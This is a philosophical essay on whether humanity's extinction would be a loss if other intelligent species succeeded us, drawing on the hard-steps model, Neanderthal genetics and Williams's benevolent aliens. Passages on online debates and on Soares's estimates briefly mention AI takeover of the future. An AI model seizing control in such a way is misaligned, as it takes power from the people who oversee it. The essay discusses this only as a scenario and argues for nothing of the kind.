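Few people who have thought about how likely intelligence is to evolve again on Earth agree on the answer. Toby Ord told Big Think that the possibility of something re-evolving is a kind of safety net, but "a much smaller chance than people imagine". The article itself calls it an overwhelmingly safe bet that intelligence would evolve again within the 500 million years or so that complex life has left.

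The optimists can cite the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who argues that evolution repeatedly reaches the same solutions because physics and biology allow only a limited number of good ones. Eyes and wings evolved several times in unrelated animals. Crows use tools, dolphins solve problems and octopuses escape from tanks. Stephen Jay Gould, also a palaeontologist, thought that rerunning the history of life would produce an entirely different outcome.

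The article opens with an example that seems to support Conway Morris. White-throated rails from Madagascar flew to the island of Aldabra and evolved into a flightless form, which drowned when the sea covered the island. After the sea fell, more rails flew over from Madagascar and also evolved to be flightless. But this was a relatively easy change, because the parent species still lived nearby and only had to lose an ability. Evolving the capacity for algebra from a chimpanzee would be harder, and evolving it from a crow may be harder still. Crows, dolphins and octopuses show that cleverness has evolved repeatedly, but as far as anyone knows, only one lineage has built a civilisation.

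The fact that humans evolved is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligent life is likely to evolve. However unlikely it is, anyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it happened. This reasoning underlies the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If our evolution included several such steps, intelligent life will be very rare even on suitable planets.

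The apparent absence of aliens also suggests that intelligent life does not arise easily, since if it did, we would expect to have seen some sign of it by now. Common Dreams (2021) reports that Holden Karnofsky, who writes about humanity's long-term future, draws on a 2018 paper by Oxford researchers to suggest that intelligent life is probably extremely rare.

Neither consideration settles p, because human extinction would not undo most of evolution. The origin of life may have been a hard step, and so may the first complex cells, but complex cells would still be widespread after either disaster. p is low only if there is a hard step between the surviving animals and a civilisation. The lack of any detected alien civilisations doesn't show whether the hard steps came early or late. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions the model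 and argues that beings like us were more likely to evolve than the model implies, though it doesn't claim this about *Homo sapiens* in particular.

A simple calculation shows how much the difficulty of the remaining steps matters. Suppose only one step remains after the pathogen, that it is equally likely to happen in any year, and that it takes τ years on average. With t years left,

p = 1 − e^(−t/τ).

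For t = 500 million years, an average wait of 500 million years gives p = 0.63, and a wait of five billion years gives p = 0.10. If large-brained animals have to evolve again after the asteroid, two such steps remain, and the chance is 0.26 with the shorter waits and 0.005 with the longer ones.

With the shorter waits, the long-run loss is 0.37F from the pathogen and 0.74F from the asteroid, so the asteroid is twice as bad. With the longer waits, the losses are 0.90F and 0.995F, so it hardly matters which animals survive. Harling's point is therefore most important if intelligence evolves fairly easily.

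### What the other species would value

So far G has been equal to F because we stipulated that the raccoon people live as well as we do. We can't stipulate this in the forward-looking version. Even if we knew that another intelligent species would evolve, we wouldn't know whether its members would be kind to their children, enslave their neighbours, or feel anything at all.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that a random species replacing humans would be as compassionate as we are. Bonobos might be, but chimpanzees or killer whales could be much worse. He reasons that humans value compassion a lot, and a random species probably values something else more. A friend suggested that any species able to colonise space would have had to learn to cooperate. Tomasik replied that it might have done so through authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to its own group.

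Nate Soares, who works on the risks of artificial intelligence, tried to put rough numbers on such futures with his colleague Rob Bensinger. They sorted outcomes into seven categories, measured over all the space our civilisation could ever reach:

- Strong Utopia: at least 95% of the potential value comes about.
- Weak Utopia: more than 5% is lost, but the result is at least as good as filling that space with glorious, merely human civilisations.
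- Pretty Good: at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022.
- Conscious Meh: worse than that but no worse than empty space, with plenty of conscious experience.
- Unconscious Meh: the same, with little or no conscious experience.
- Weak Dystopia: worse than empty space.
- Strong Dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

In one of the futures they rated, a random alien species takes over tomorrow with a superintelligent AI that does what the aliens want. Soares expects most such futures to be Pretty Good or one of the two kinds of Meh. He thinks Weak Dystopias are fairly rare and gives Strong Dystopia a chance of less than half a per cent. He puts the chance that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few, at only a quarter to a third, and sees about a one-in-four chance that his thinking on this contains a huge mistake. He suspects that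 a future run by aliens is much better than an empty one but orders of magnitude less valuable than one run by humans who never build superintelligence.

Soares thinks that our wide concern for others arose largely by accident. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, weren't intelligent enough to calculate what each favour would bring them, and evolved too fast for natural selection to reduce the resulting kindness. Other species may not have had the same luck. He imagines ant-like aliens who trade with us only because they can't kill us, but he would still be pleased to meet them.

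These numbers are for aliens from other planets, and Soares calls them rough and unstable. A species that evolved here from chimpanzees, or even from raccoons, would probably share more with us than aliens would, because mammals already care for their young and form attachments.

Riché starts from the opposite assumption, that a space-faring civilisation descended from humans will produce about as much value, for the resources it uses, as any other. This is a principle of mediocrity, which treats humanity as typical unless there is information that sets it apart. He adds in *The convergent path to the stars* that we know very little about how a species' traits affect its distant future, so we could expect much more or less from humanity only if it looked strongly abnormal.

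The table shows the long-run loss from human extinction, F − pG, as a share of F (leaving out L).

| Value of the other species' future | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as ours (G = F) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Half as good (G = 0.5F) | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| A hundredth as good (G = 0.01F) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Worse than nothing (G = −0.5F) | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.45 |

If the mediocrity assumption is right, p matters greatly. But it makes little difference if Soares's suspicion also holds for species that evolve on Earth, because successors would then recover only about one per cent of what was lost, even if they were certain to evolve.

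The sign of F, the value of the human future, also matters. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz imagine Ana, who expects a human future in space to be bad, and Chris, who expects it to be good. They assume that any other civilisation would be worse than a human one by Ana's standards. Suppose Ana puts F at −10, the value of another civilisation's future (G) at −20, and the chance that one would replace humans (p) at 0.6. Preventing extinction is then worth −10 + 12 = 2, so she should want humans to survive even though she expects them to do harm. For Chris, the possibility of a replacement could make preventing extinction either less or more valuable. If he puts F at 10 and G at 5, with the same p, preventing extinction is worth 7 to him instead of 10. If he puts G at −5, it is worth 13.

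Whether humanity is typical depends partly on who sets the standard. We would have no reason to expect an unusually good or bad future from a species drawn at random that we knew nothing about. But we judge futures by human standards, so we should expect to prefer a human future to that of a random species, even without knowing anything about the other species. Riché himself gives a reason of this kind. If there are no objective moral truths for every species to find, humans are more likely than others to bring about what humans value. If there are such truths, intelligent species might converge on them, which makes the mediocrity assumption more plausible.

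Even then, we would want evidence about humans, and that evidence is mixed. Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer in Riché's collection of quotations, notes that humans have gradually extended their concern from the tribe to other people and partly to animals. They have also committed genocide and built factory farms. He adds that we have evidence from only one species.

### Doubt about values and preference for one's own species

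Doubt about another species' values and preference for one's own can both lead someone to rate G below F. Let w be the lives humans would live in the future, and w′ the lives the raccoon people would live. The difference between the two futures splits into two parts:

F − G = [V(w, h) − V(w, r)] + [V(w, r) − V(w′, r)].

Only the first bracket bears on species-neutrality, which requires it to be zero. Tomasik's worry about killer whales belongs entirely in the second.

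Suppose a reliable report from sixty million years in the future showed that the raccoon people are conscious, are kinder to strangers than we ever were, and have abolished their equivalent of the factory farm. Someone who had preferred a human future only because they doubted the raccoon people's values would then rate the raccoon people's future at least as highly as ours. Anyone who believed the report and still thought the world would be better with humans in it would have a preference for humans that those doubts don't explain.

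Ord thinks intelligent life is unlikely to re-evolve, but he doesn't seem to prefer humans to another intelligent species. Although he has written a book about protecting humanity, *Existential risks are not just about humanity* quotes him as saying of his focus on humanity, "It is not that I think only humans count."

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge futures by the moral preferences we would have after ideal reflection, and they suppose that those preferences depend partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain. A raccoon philosopher could make the same argument about raccoons and conclude that a raccoon future was better. If both arguments are sound, each gives its author a reason to favour their own species' future, but neither shows which future has more impersonal value. To show that a human future has more, Brauner and Grosse-Holz would need to add that human reflection is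 more likely than raccoon reflection to find out what is really good, and the fact that we are the ones reflecting isn't evidence of that.

Soares accepts that his standard comes from human brains, since he can't see where else it could come from. He denies that it therefore favours humans, just as a citizen of one country can sincerely care about people in all countries. Most of what he says supports this. He would welcome successors with entirely new kinds of minds, and he would protect a weak alien species from a strong one even if neither ever thanked us. But he also says that "better" probably means better by values that give kinds of fun that originated with humans a fair share of the universe. This is a preference for our own species if only humans are owed such a share, but a principle of fairness between civilisations if every species is owed one, in which case the raccoon people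 could claim theirs too.

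## Neanderthals in our place

Unlike the invented raccoon people, Neanderthals were a real intelligent species that shared the Earth with humans and then disappeared. They lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Few people today seem to wish that Neanderthals had survived instead of us. If that attitude is right, it may affect how we should view our own disappearance.

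### How they disappeared

Modern humans spread from Africa into Eurasia between about 60,000 and 40,000 years ago and lived alongside Neanderthals for several thousand years. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups. Neanderthals may have been so few and scattered that they inbred, struggled to find mates or died out by chance. Climate change or new diseases may have killed them. Modern humans may have outcompeted them for food and land. Or the two may have interbred until no separate Neanderthal population was left. More than one of these explanations could be true.

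Genetic studies give the first explanation mixed support. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compared mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, with the distribution of archaeological sites. Almost all the late Neanderthals in the sample descend from one maternal lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago, possibly in south-western France. The population then shrank rapidly between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago. According to the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population*, low genetic diversity and isolation may have contributed to the extinction. But *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful mutations had not built up over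 time. Both could be right, since a population can have little diversity for a very long time without deteriorating, and then collapse for another reason.

The model by Amadei and colleagues shows that interbreeding alone could have almost completely replaced Neanderthal genes with modern human ones within 10,000 to 30,000 years, if small groups of modern humans kept joining Neanderthal communities. This would have required no catastrophe and no advantage on either side. The DNA recovered so far doesn't fit this very well. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 16 Neanderthals with usable nuclear DNA from the species' last 10,000 years or so, and none of them shows recent modern human ancestry. All 13 modern humans from Eurasia with known genomes from more than 40,000 years ago show Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Perhaps the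 children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans. That would explain the pattern, but it would also mean that modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals while the remaining Neanderthal communities died out.

### Why this was not a clean replacement

Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, estimate that Neanderthal DNA makes up about 2% of the genome on average in living people outside Africa, with individuals ranging from 1% to 4%. The share may have been 6% to 10% soon after Neanderthals and modern humans mixed. African genomes also contain small amounts of Neanderthal DNA, probably because some people with Neanderthal ancestors moved back to Africa.

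Different people carry different pieces of Neanderthal DNA. *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* (Chen, Velazquez-Arcelay and Capra, 2025) examined twelve published maps of where this DNA occurs in living people. About 77% of the human genome is marked as Neanderthal in at least one person by at least one map, but the maps it compared all agree on only about 4%.

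In one sense, Neanderthals have done very well. If six billion people each carry 2%, they have as much Neanderthal DNA between them as 120 million Neanderthals would, which is 12,000 times as much as when about 10,000 Neanderthals were alive. Yet nobody would say that Neanderthals are flourishing, since whatever they said to one another is lost and can't be recovered from their DNA.

This partial absorption makes the Neanderthals an imperfect example of replacement, because many of us, their successors, are also their descendants. It is also uncertain whether one species replaced another. National Geographic's *The last days of the Neanderthals* reports that some scholars count Neanderthals as a subspecies that the arrivals from Africa reabsorbed, because members of one species can interbreed and have fertile offspring. Others think the physical and genetic differences are large enough for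 two species. If the first group is right, the species never changed, and our attitude to the Neanderthals' disappearance is no evidence about species-neutrality.

The mixing went both ways. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on Neanderthal origins, estimates that Neanderthals inherited about 5% of their ancestry from early modern humans, hundreds of thousands of years before the two groups last met.

### Three versions of the case

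*Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals. In one thought experiment, this history is reversed and the Neanderthals outlasted us. In another, Neanderthals live among us today and come to dominate.

Putting Neanderthals in our place would have changed much more than the species. Besides a small population and no cities, the archaeologist Penny Spikins, writing in Sapiens, expects shorter lives but fewer epidemics, probably no domesticated animals, and less damage to the environment. Mammoths might still be alive. These differences do not all favour the same history.

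The third version comes from an online argument about whether artificial intelligence would wipe us out. One participant imagined that we brought Neanderthals back, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and let them join our society until there were enough of them to defeat us. This participant still doubted that humans would go extinct, because the Neanderthals would probably have reasons not to want to kill us, even if their values differed from ours. Another commenter replied that the discussion had been about a takeover, which need not mean extinction. To this commenter, a takeover by Neanderthals did not seem very bad, and it would seem better still if their culture included the idea of thinking carefully about what to do with the resources of the universe.

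Both participants were imagining a world in which humans survive. Billions of people could live comfortably under Neanderthal government, so someone could accept the takeover and still be appalled by human extinction. The Neanderthals in this story also grew up in our society and would presumably speak our languages and know our history. That would make them our cultural heirs in a way that the Neanderthals of the reversal could not be.

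In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins asked about the pros and cons of reconstructing a living Neanderthal. A response on UnHerd opposed the idea, partly because the new Neanderthals would exist to serve other people's purposes, but allowed that bringing them back might count as making amends if the extinction was our fault. It is hard to see who would receive the amends. Any Neanderthals our ancestors wronged are dead, and the new ones would have human foster parents and no Neanderthal customs. Anyone who thinks their birth would repair the loss must think the loss was the species itself and not its way of life.

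### The consistency argument

The Neanderthals' disappearance can serve as a premise in an argument about ours:

1. The disappearance of the Neanderthals was no great loss to the world.
2. It was no great loss because we followed, and our lives have been at least as good as theirs.
3. If good successors made up for the loss of the Neanderthals, equally worthy successors would make up for the loss of us.
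4. So if worthy successors followed us, our disappearance would be no great loss.

The conclusion is close to replaceability, so someone can accept species-neutrality and still reject it.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because "we followed" is misleading. Modern humans already existed when the Neanderthals died out, and people in Africa and Asia might well have invented farming and writing if Neanderthals had kept part of Europe. The loss is the value of a history in which both survived minus the value of the actual one. Most of our achievements are in both histories, so they cancel out. The remaining loss is mainly the value of the Neanderthal lives that never happened, minus whatever extra value we got from having their land. If their population had stayed at 10,000 and they had lived 30 years on average, about 13 million more of them would have lived by now.

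Successors therefore make up for a loss only to the extent that it allowed them to do better than they otherwise could have. Likewise, if happier minds could flourish alongside humans, their happiness is no reason to think that nothing is lost when humans die out. The consistency argument works best when there is room for only one species.

Even if there was room for only one species, it isn't absurd for someone who wants to reject the conclusion to say that the disappearance of the Neanderthals was a great loss. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues describe two Belgian sites where the Neanderthals were genetically similar but seem to have treated their dead very differently. At Spy, they may have buried them, although archaeologists dispute this. At Goyet, somebody appears to have eaten them. If near neighbours could differ so much, there may have been many Neanderthal ways of life, and we will never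 know most of them.

Like the visitor to the valley, anyone who responds this way rejects replaceability but can keep species-neutrality. They can also think that the world is better on the whole for having us in it, even though the loss was great.

Fotiadou and colleagues found that one lineage of Neanderthals seems to have largely replaced the others after about 65,000 years ago, though so far the evidence comes only from maternal DNA. If she regrets the loss of particular peoples and their customs, she should regret that earlier replacement too. If she regrets only the later one, she seems to value the existence of the Neanderthal species as such. Perhaps she thinks a world with two intelligent species is better than a world with one, even if the lives in it are otherwise the same. This view would strictly be inconsistent with species-neutrality, but it would not favour humans.

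The other response is that the two cases differ. There are more than eight billion of us, compared with only about 10,000 Neanderthals. We have libraries, while they left tools and bones. We also make plans for our great-grandchildren, which Neanderthals did not do as far as anyone knows. These differences are real and all concern the lives (w), so someone who is neutral between species can appeal to all of them.

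But appealing to these differences doesn't help us if our successors are much more impressive than we are. A civilisation of trillions, spread over many planets, could say that there were only eight billion of us, that we had hardly begun, and that our plans were short-term. If small numbers and modest achievements made the loss of the Neanderthals minor, they would also make the loss of humanity minor from that civilisation's point of view. This reasoning also leaves out the future. A Neanderthal civilisation might have had as many years ahead of it as ours, and Parfit thought our extinction would be so bad mainly because of the history that would never happen.

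I doubt that having the Neanderthals among our ancestors makes their disappearance much less of a loss. The first draft of the Neanderthal genome revealed in 2010 that they had interbred with modern humans. It is hard to believe that anyone who regretted their disappearance in 2009 felt much better the next year. Similarly, not many people would be comforted to learn that our own successors would be 2% human.

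### Why the winners don't regret it

So far the first premise has rested on the fact that hardly anyone regrets how things turned out, but everyone we can ask belongs to the side that survived.

In *Précis of The View from Here*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016) explains why we should expect such people not to feel regret. He defines "all-in regret" as a preference that a past event had not happened, strong enough that we would undo it if we could. Affirming the event means having the opposite preference, so nobody can affirm and all-in regret the same thing at the same time. When we love someone, we affirm that person's existence, and this commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it. Wallace calls this the "affirmation dynamic".

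Wallace's example is a girl who decides at fourteen to have a child, when she can't look after it properly. It seems that she should have waited. But she loves the child, who would not have existed if she had waited, so she can no longer regret her decision. Wallace thinks the decision was still unjustified when she made it, and that she can see this.

If Neanderthals had kept Europe, our ancestors would have lived in different places and had children with different people, so nobody now alive would have been born. On Wallace's view, a man who loves his daughter is therefore committed to affirming the disappearance of the Neanderthals, even if modern humans had hunted them down. Wallace accepts that our attachments may commit us to affirming atrocities, and calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

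The man's lack of regret is therefore poor evidence that nothing was lost. Suppose 99 people in 100 would feel no regret if the disappearance had been harmless, and 95 in 100 would feel none if it had been a terrible loss. Someone who first thinks the two equally likely, and then learns that a randomly chosen person feels no regret, should raise the probability that it was harmless from 50% to only 51%.

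The philosopher Thomas Nagel disagrees that love commits us to so much. In *The View from Here*, his review of Wallace's book in the London Review of Books, he suggests a "statute of limitations" that lets us take much of the past as given and limit our affirmations and regrets to what came after. That seems sensible for something that happened 40,000 years ago, but it doesn't help the consistency argument, because if we take the Neanderthals' disappearance as given, our calm about it isn't a judgement about whether it was a loss.

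Wallace also discusses a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family and does great work in the South Seas. Wallace thinks the painter should be deeply ambivalent, because his family still exist and have a complaint against him. The young mother has no such reason for ambivalence, since the person she might have wronged is glad to be alive. In the Neanderthal case, the winners may feel untroubled partly because nobody is left to complain, which is an uncomfortable reason to trust their judgment.

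There is also a simpler explanation. On Wallace's account in *Replies*, valuing something includes being disposed to feel sad when it is damaged or destroyed. But people can only grieve for things they know about, and we don't know any Neanderthal by name.

People's judgments after they set their attachments aside are a better test than regret. One way to set attachments aside is to take the other side's view.

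### What a Neanderthal could have said

Imagine a Neanderthal woman living in the Meuse valley 43,000 years ago. A visitor from the future tells her that within a few thousand years her people will be gone, replaced by newcomers from the south. The visitor assures her that this will be worth it, because the newcomers will eventually have hospitals, string quartets and a proof that there are infinitely many primes.

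She could reasonably reply that the newcomers have no right to drive her family off their hunting grounds, whatever their descendants achieve. She could say that she cares more about her own grandchildren than about theirs, and intends to keep doing so. She could ask what will happen to the stories her mother told her, and say that she wants somebody to keep telling them even if the newcomers' stories are better. If the visitor was honest about the last few centuries, she might also question whether things had gone so well.

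The first of these replies appeals to rights, the second to an agent-relative reason, and the third to conservatism about existing value. The fourth is a doubt about the successors' lives. None conflicts with species-neutrality, and we could give all four to our own successors.

She might also say that the future will be worse simply because the people in it won't be Neanderthals. Suppose the visitor offers a future in which the newcomers learn her mother's stories, share the hunting grounds and live as well as her own people would have, and she still insists that their lives count for less because their brows are flatter. Most of us would think she was wrong, even if we understood why she felt that way. If we say the same about humans, we need to explain why she is mistaken and we are not.

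Loyalty of the kind Williams described might excuse both her and us, but it would not give a human future more impersonal value.

### Neanderthals, apes, octopuses and strangers

Suppose someone has thought about all this and is quite content for Neanderthals to succeed us. She may be neutral between species. Or she may be content because Neanderthals are close relatives, who had faces like ours and could have children with us, and so she counts them as her own kind along with *Homo sapiens*.

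We can vary the thought experiment by making the successors less and less closely related to us. The Neanderthals are the closest, since their lineage split from ours between 500,000 and 800,000 years ago, depending on the estimate. The next successors are descendants of another ape, whose ancestors separated from ours several million years ago. They are followed by descendants of octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than half a billion years ago, and finally by minds that share no ancestor with us. In each case, the successors live as well as we do, arrive without violence, and learn the same amount about our history.

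If species-neutrality explains her contentment, she should be equally content with all of them, but her contentment should fade as the successors become more distantly related if kinship explains it. Her contentment could also stay the same and then drop suddenly, which would suggest that she cares about some property that only the earlier successors have.

As the successors become stranger, it gets harder to imagine them living the same lives, so it helps to consider a case where kinship and character favour different successors. Suppose the Neanderthals are solitary and humourless, while the octopuses have close friendships, make jokes and sit up all night with the sick. Someone who prefers the octopuses is judging by what the lives contain, while someone who still prefers the Neanderthals may be judging by ancestry.

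In the online discussion that produced the third version, one commenter would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens. They put the result at 50% to 90% of the value of human control, mostly because they were uncertain what aliens value. They would also be pretty happy to hand it to dogs whose intelligence had been raised to ours, but expected only 10% to 30% of the value if AIs took over. These judgments don't seem to depend on kinship, since the commenter would accept aliens as well as dogs, which are far closer to us, and rated aliens above AIs, even though AIs learn from human writing and aliens have never seen it.

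Another participant suspected a bias towards evolved beings. The commenter's main explanation was that AIs that seized control would probably do worse things with it. This is a claim about w. But the commenter also argued that aliens and dogs are in a somewhat similar position to us, so we should be willing to swap places with them. This reason appeals to neither neutrality nor kinship. It resembles a principle of fairness between creatures that found themselves alive without anyone having designed them, and it would cover the octopuses as easily as the Neanderthals. Whether it conflicts with species-neutrality depends on whether having evolved makes a life better in some way we could describe. Someone who ranked one of two otherwise identical lives lower only because its owner had been built would be attaching value to origin itself.

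## Benevolent aliens who would reform or remove humanity

Williams wrote *The Human Prejudice* mainly about humans and other animals, to answer critics of "speciesism" who think that favouring humans because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Animals can't join in that argument, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. At the end of the essay, he imagines visitors from another planet who could join in and might have plans for us.

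### Hungry, disgusting and managerial visitors

Williams begins with an example from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick suggested that if we may eat animals because we are cleverer than they are, then aliens who are cleverer than us by the same margin may eat us. Williams replies that a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands rather than how far it falls short of us.

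Under a margin rule, one creature may eat another if its understanding is greater by a large enough margin, so sufficiently clever visitors may eat us. Under a threshold rule, one creature may eat another only if the other's understanding is below a fixed level. If cows fall below that level and we don't, we may eat cows but no visitor may eat us. Neither rule mentions species, so a person who accepts the threshold rule can object to being eaten without claiming any privilege for humans. But that person has to justify the level, because the visitors may propose a higher one that we fall below.

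Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the rights of alien visitors who proposed to eat us. He quotes Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century egoist, who held that a tiger attacking him was in the right and that he was also in the right to strike it down. Invaders like those in *Independence Day* are also an easy case, as are visitors who offer help that we recognise as help. Williams complains that films make the question even easier because their friendly aliens tend to be furry or cute.

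Williams imagines aliens whose faces seethe with what seem to be worms, but who are kind and want to live with us, rather closely. A philosopher might point out that their kindness matters morally and their looks don't. Williams then adds that they may want, in their unaggressive way, to make the world what we would call more disgusting, though they would presumably say they were improving it. If the change makes people miserable, that misery counts against it in anyone's ranking of outcomes. It is hard to see why the world's appearance should count as a further objection, since the aliens could find our faces just as disgusting.

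Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, uses a more appealing visitor in the Nautilus article *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?*. He thinks the film character E.T. challenges the moral significance of the species boundary, because we recognise feelings like ours in him and have no history of eating his kind. But E.T. is one of Williams's examples of a cute alien, and an audience that loved him might well recoil from the worm-faced visitors. That wouldn't show a preference for humans either, because they would probably recoil from a human with the same face.

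The next visitors are moderately good-looking, very benevolent and very reasonable. They have learned from long experience of running peaceful societies that too much cultural autonomy, or too much assertiveness about one's own species, leads to trouble. They will therefore painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join these visitors on principle, and not merely because we couldn't beat them.

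Humans survive this reform, so the species (s) stays the same, but their lives (w) become more peaceful and lose some of their customs and independence. Someone who is entirely neutral between species can detest the plan, and would detest it just as much if the managers were human civil servants. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against several critics, including the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Grau remarks that Savulescu treats the managers as if they would remove only our bias towards our own species, and seems to find nothing wrong with such brainwashing.

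### From reform to removal

Williams expects the threatened humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He compares the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, defending its culture against a larger group that wants to absorb it. They appeal to loyalty to one's species, an ethical concept he thinks we already have. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without first asking what they are like. We seldom spell the concept out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

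Williams doesn't think the collaborators are confused. They need arguments that other humans can understand, but they can appeal to principles they share with the aliens, just as a Basque who favours assimilation needn't argue from Basque culture. Those principles might not support the collaborators, since the two species might be too different to live together and might do better to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. But if they are to live together, the aliens may know from experience that tolerating human prejudices leads to instability and injustice. On those assumptions, Williams says, the collaborators are right.

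Williams's aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and they know our history. He adds that they might conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never get better until we are removed. He does not claim that such aliens would have to think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But the collaborators might agree, and if they were reluctant, he does not see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice.

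Williams's aliens reform humanity or remove it. Williams doesn't describe a happier population taking our place or say who would live on Earth afterwards. This affects what the case can test, because removing us and replacing us are improvements under different conditions. Let H be what human lives from now on are worth to the people who live them, and D the harm that humans will do to everyone else. Removing us is an improvement only if D is greater than H. Replacing us with harmless successors whose lives are worth G is an improvement whenever G is greater than H − D.

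Suppose the value of human lives is 10. If humans are harmless, removing us loses 10, but replacing us with successors whose lives are worth 12 gains 2. If humans do harm worth 15, removing us gains 5 even if the Earth stays empty. Someone could therefore side with Williams's aliens because humans are dangerous, while thinking that harmless people are never replaceable. To test replaceability, the story has to include aliens who settle here and live at least as well as we did.

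### The argument in premises

Williams doesn't set his argument out formally, but it can take this form:

1. There is no cosmic point of view from which human loyalties could turn out to be mistaken.
2. Loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical concept.
3. People who reject that concept as a prejudice can resist removal only on grounds that they share with the aliens.
4. Those grounds might favour removal, and people who felt reluctant to accept this could not be sure that their reluctance was not the prejudice they reject.
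5. So people who reject loyalty to their species cannot be sure that they are entitled to resist removal.

The conclusion concerns only what such people can be sure of, and it doesn't show that the resisters are right. Loyalty to one's noble family is a coherent concept, and people have done terrible things out of it. Williams accepts that we can argue about the merits of group loyalty, and he mentions the coercion, lies and violence that often come with it. A resister may have a reason that a collaborator lacks, but she can't be sure it is a good one.

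Savulescu, a personist, denies that his side needs a cosmic point of view. He thinks a being matters because it is a person, with abilities such as self-awareness and rationality, not because of its species. Grau quotes him as saying that we have reason to value these abilities, just as the badness of pain gives us reason to relieve it. Williams thought that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what already motivates them could lead them to do it.

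Grau objects that Savulescu assumes that Williams was wrong about reasons. He adds that even if some reasons don't depend on anyone's motives, a reason for humans to care about humanity could be among them. That seems correct, but neither Grau nor Savulescu has shown whether such a reason exists.

Singer's impartiality doesn't require the universe to have a point of view either. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he borrows Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for the human ability to give equal concern to all sentient beings. Williams therefore can't dismiss Singer's standard merely because the universe has no point of view. He would answer that equal concern is also a human point of view, with no special authority over our others.

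### "Which side are you on?"

At this point, Williams writes, there seems to be only one question left to ask: "Which side are you on?" He is not trying to prove that humans are better than the aliens. The collaborator wants a justification that would satisfy any rational being, and Williams thinks that eventually there are none left to give. The question is also the title of a union song from the Kentucky coal strikes of the 1930s, when a miner who was asked it was expected to declare his loyalty, not to judge the dispute impartially.

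Anyone who immediately answers "ours" to the question seems to have the loyalty that critics of speciesism call a prejudice. Williams warns that people who hope to justify every human trait to some higher authority will end up deceiving themselves or hating humanity.

But a reader may answer "ours" for reasons other than loyalty to her species. She may want to stay alive or protect her children, or she may think that nobody should kill billions of people. To separate these reasons from loyalty, we can suppose instead that the benevolent aliens are about to remove a quarrelsome but otherwise decent nonhuman species from a planet she will never visit. If she sides with these victims as readily as she sided with humans, her first answer didn't depend on the victims being human.

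Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) applies Williams's question to aliens called Gorgons, who are far more advanced than we are and might want to experiment on us. The post argues that morally advanced Gorgons would follow something like the "prime directive" of science fiction, a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations. It raises Williams's question only for the remote possibility that the Gorgons are malevolent and attack. Williams found that kind of case easy and reserved his question for visitors who mean well. The prime directive is a better reply to him, since it suggests that good aliens would leave us alone, but it is less reassuring if we threaten our neighbours, because the aliens might then have to interfere.

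In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He considers it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing us. But if there were no alternative, he thinks we should reject our species instinct as we would any other tribal instinct.

Williams offers a conclusion as a warning, and Singer accepts it. Grau admires the candour and suspects that argument won't resolve the disagreement. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books, describes a similar choice. The books' arguments seem to support giving humans a far lower priority, though each author stops short of saying so. A reader can accept that conclusion or consider it absurd enough to refute the arguments.

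Singer's answer commits him to less than it seems to. It applies only if nothing short of removal would prevent something worse, and anyone who hears that claim should doubt it. Suppose that one in a thousand groups that say the world would be better without some other group is right, and that these aliens' evidence is fifty times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. The chance that they are right is then 50/1,049, or just under 5%. Singer accepts strict rules against killing for similar practical reasons, though he would break such a rule in an extreme enough case. He could endorse a rule against ever helping to remove a people and still think that there could be an exception.

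Williams gives another reason to expect impartial morality to end badly for us. Many utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer, who knows about everyone's suffering and minds all of it equally. He thinks anyone who really took on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable. If we let the experience guide us, he says, we would annihilate the planet.

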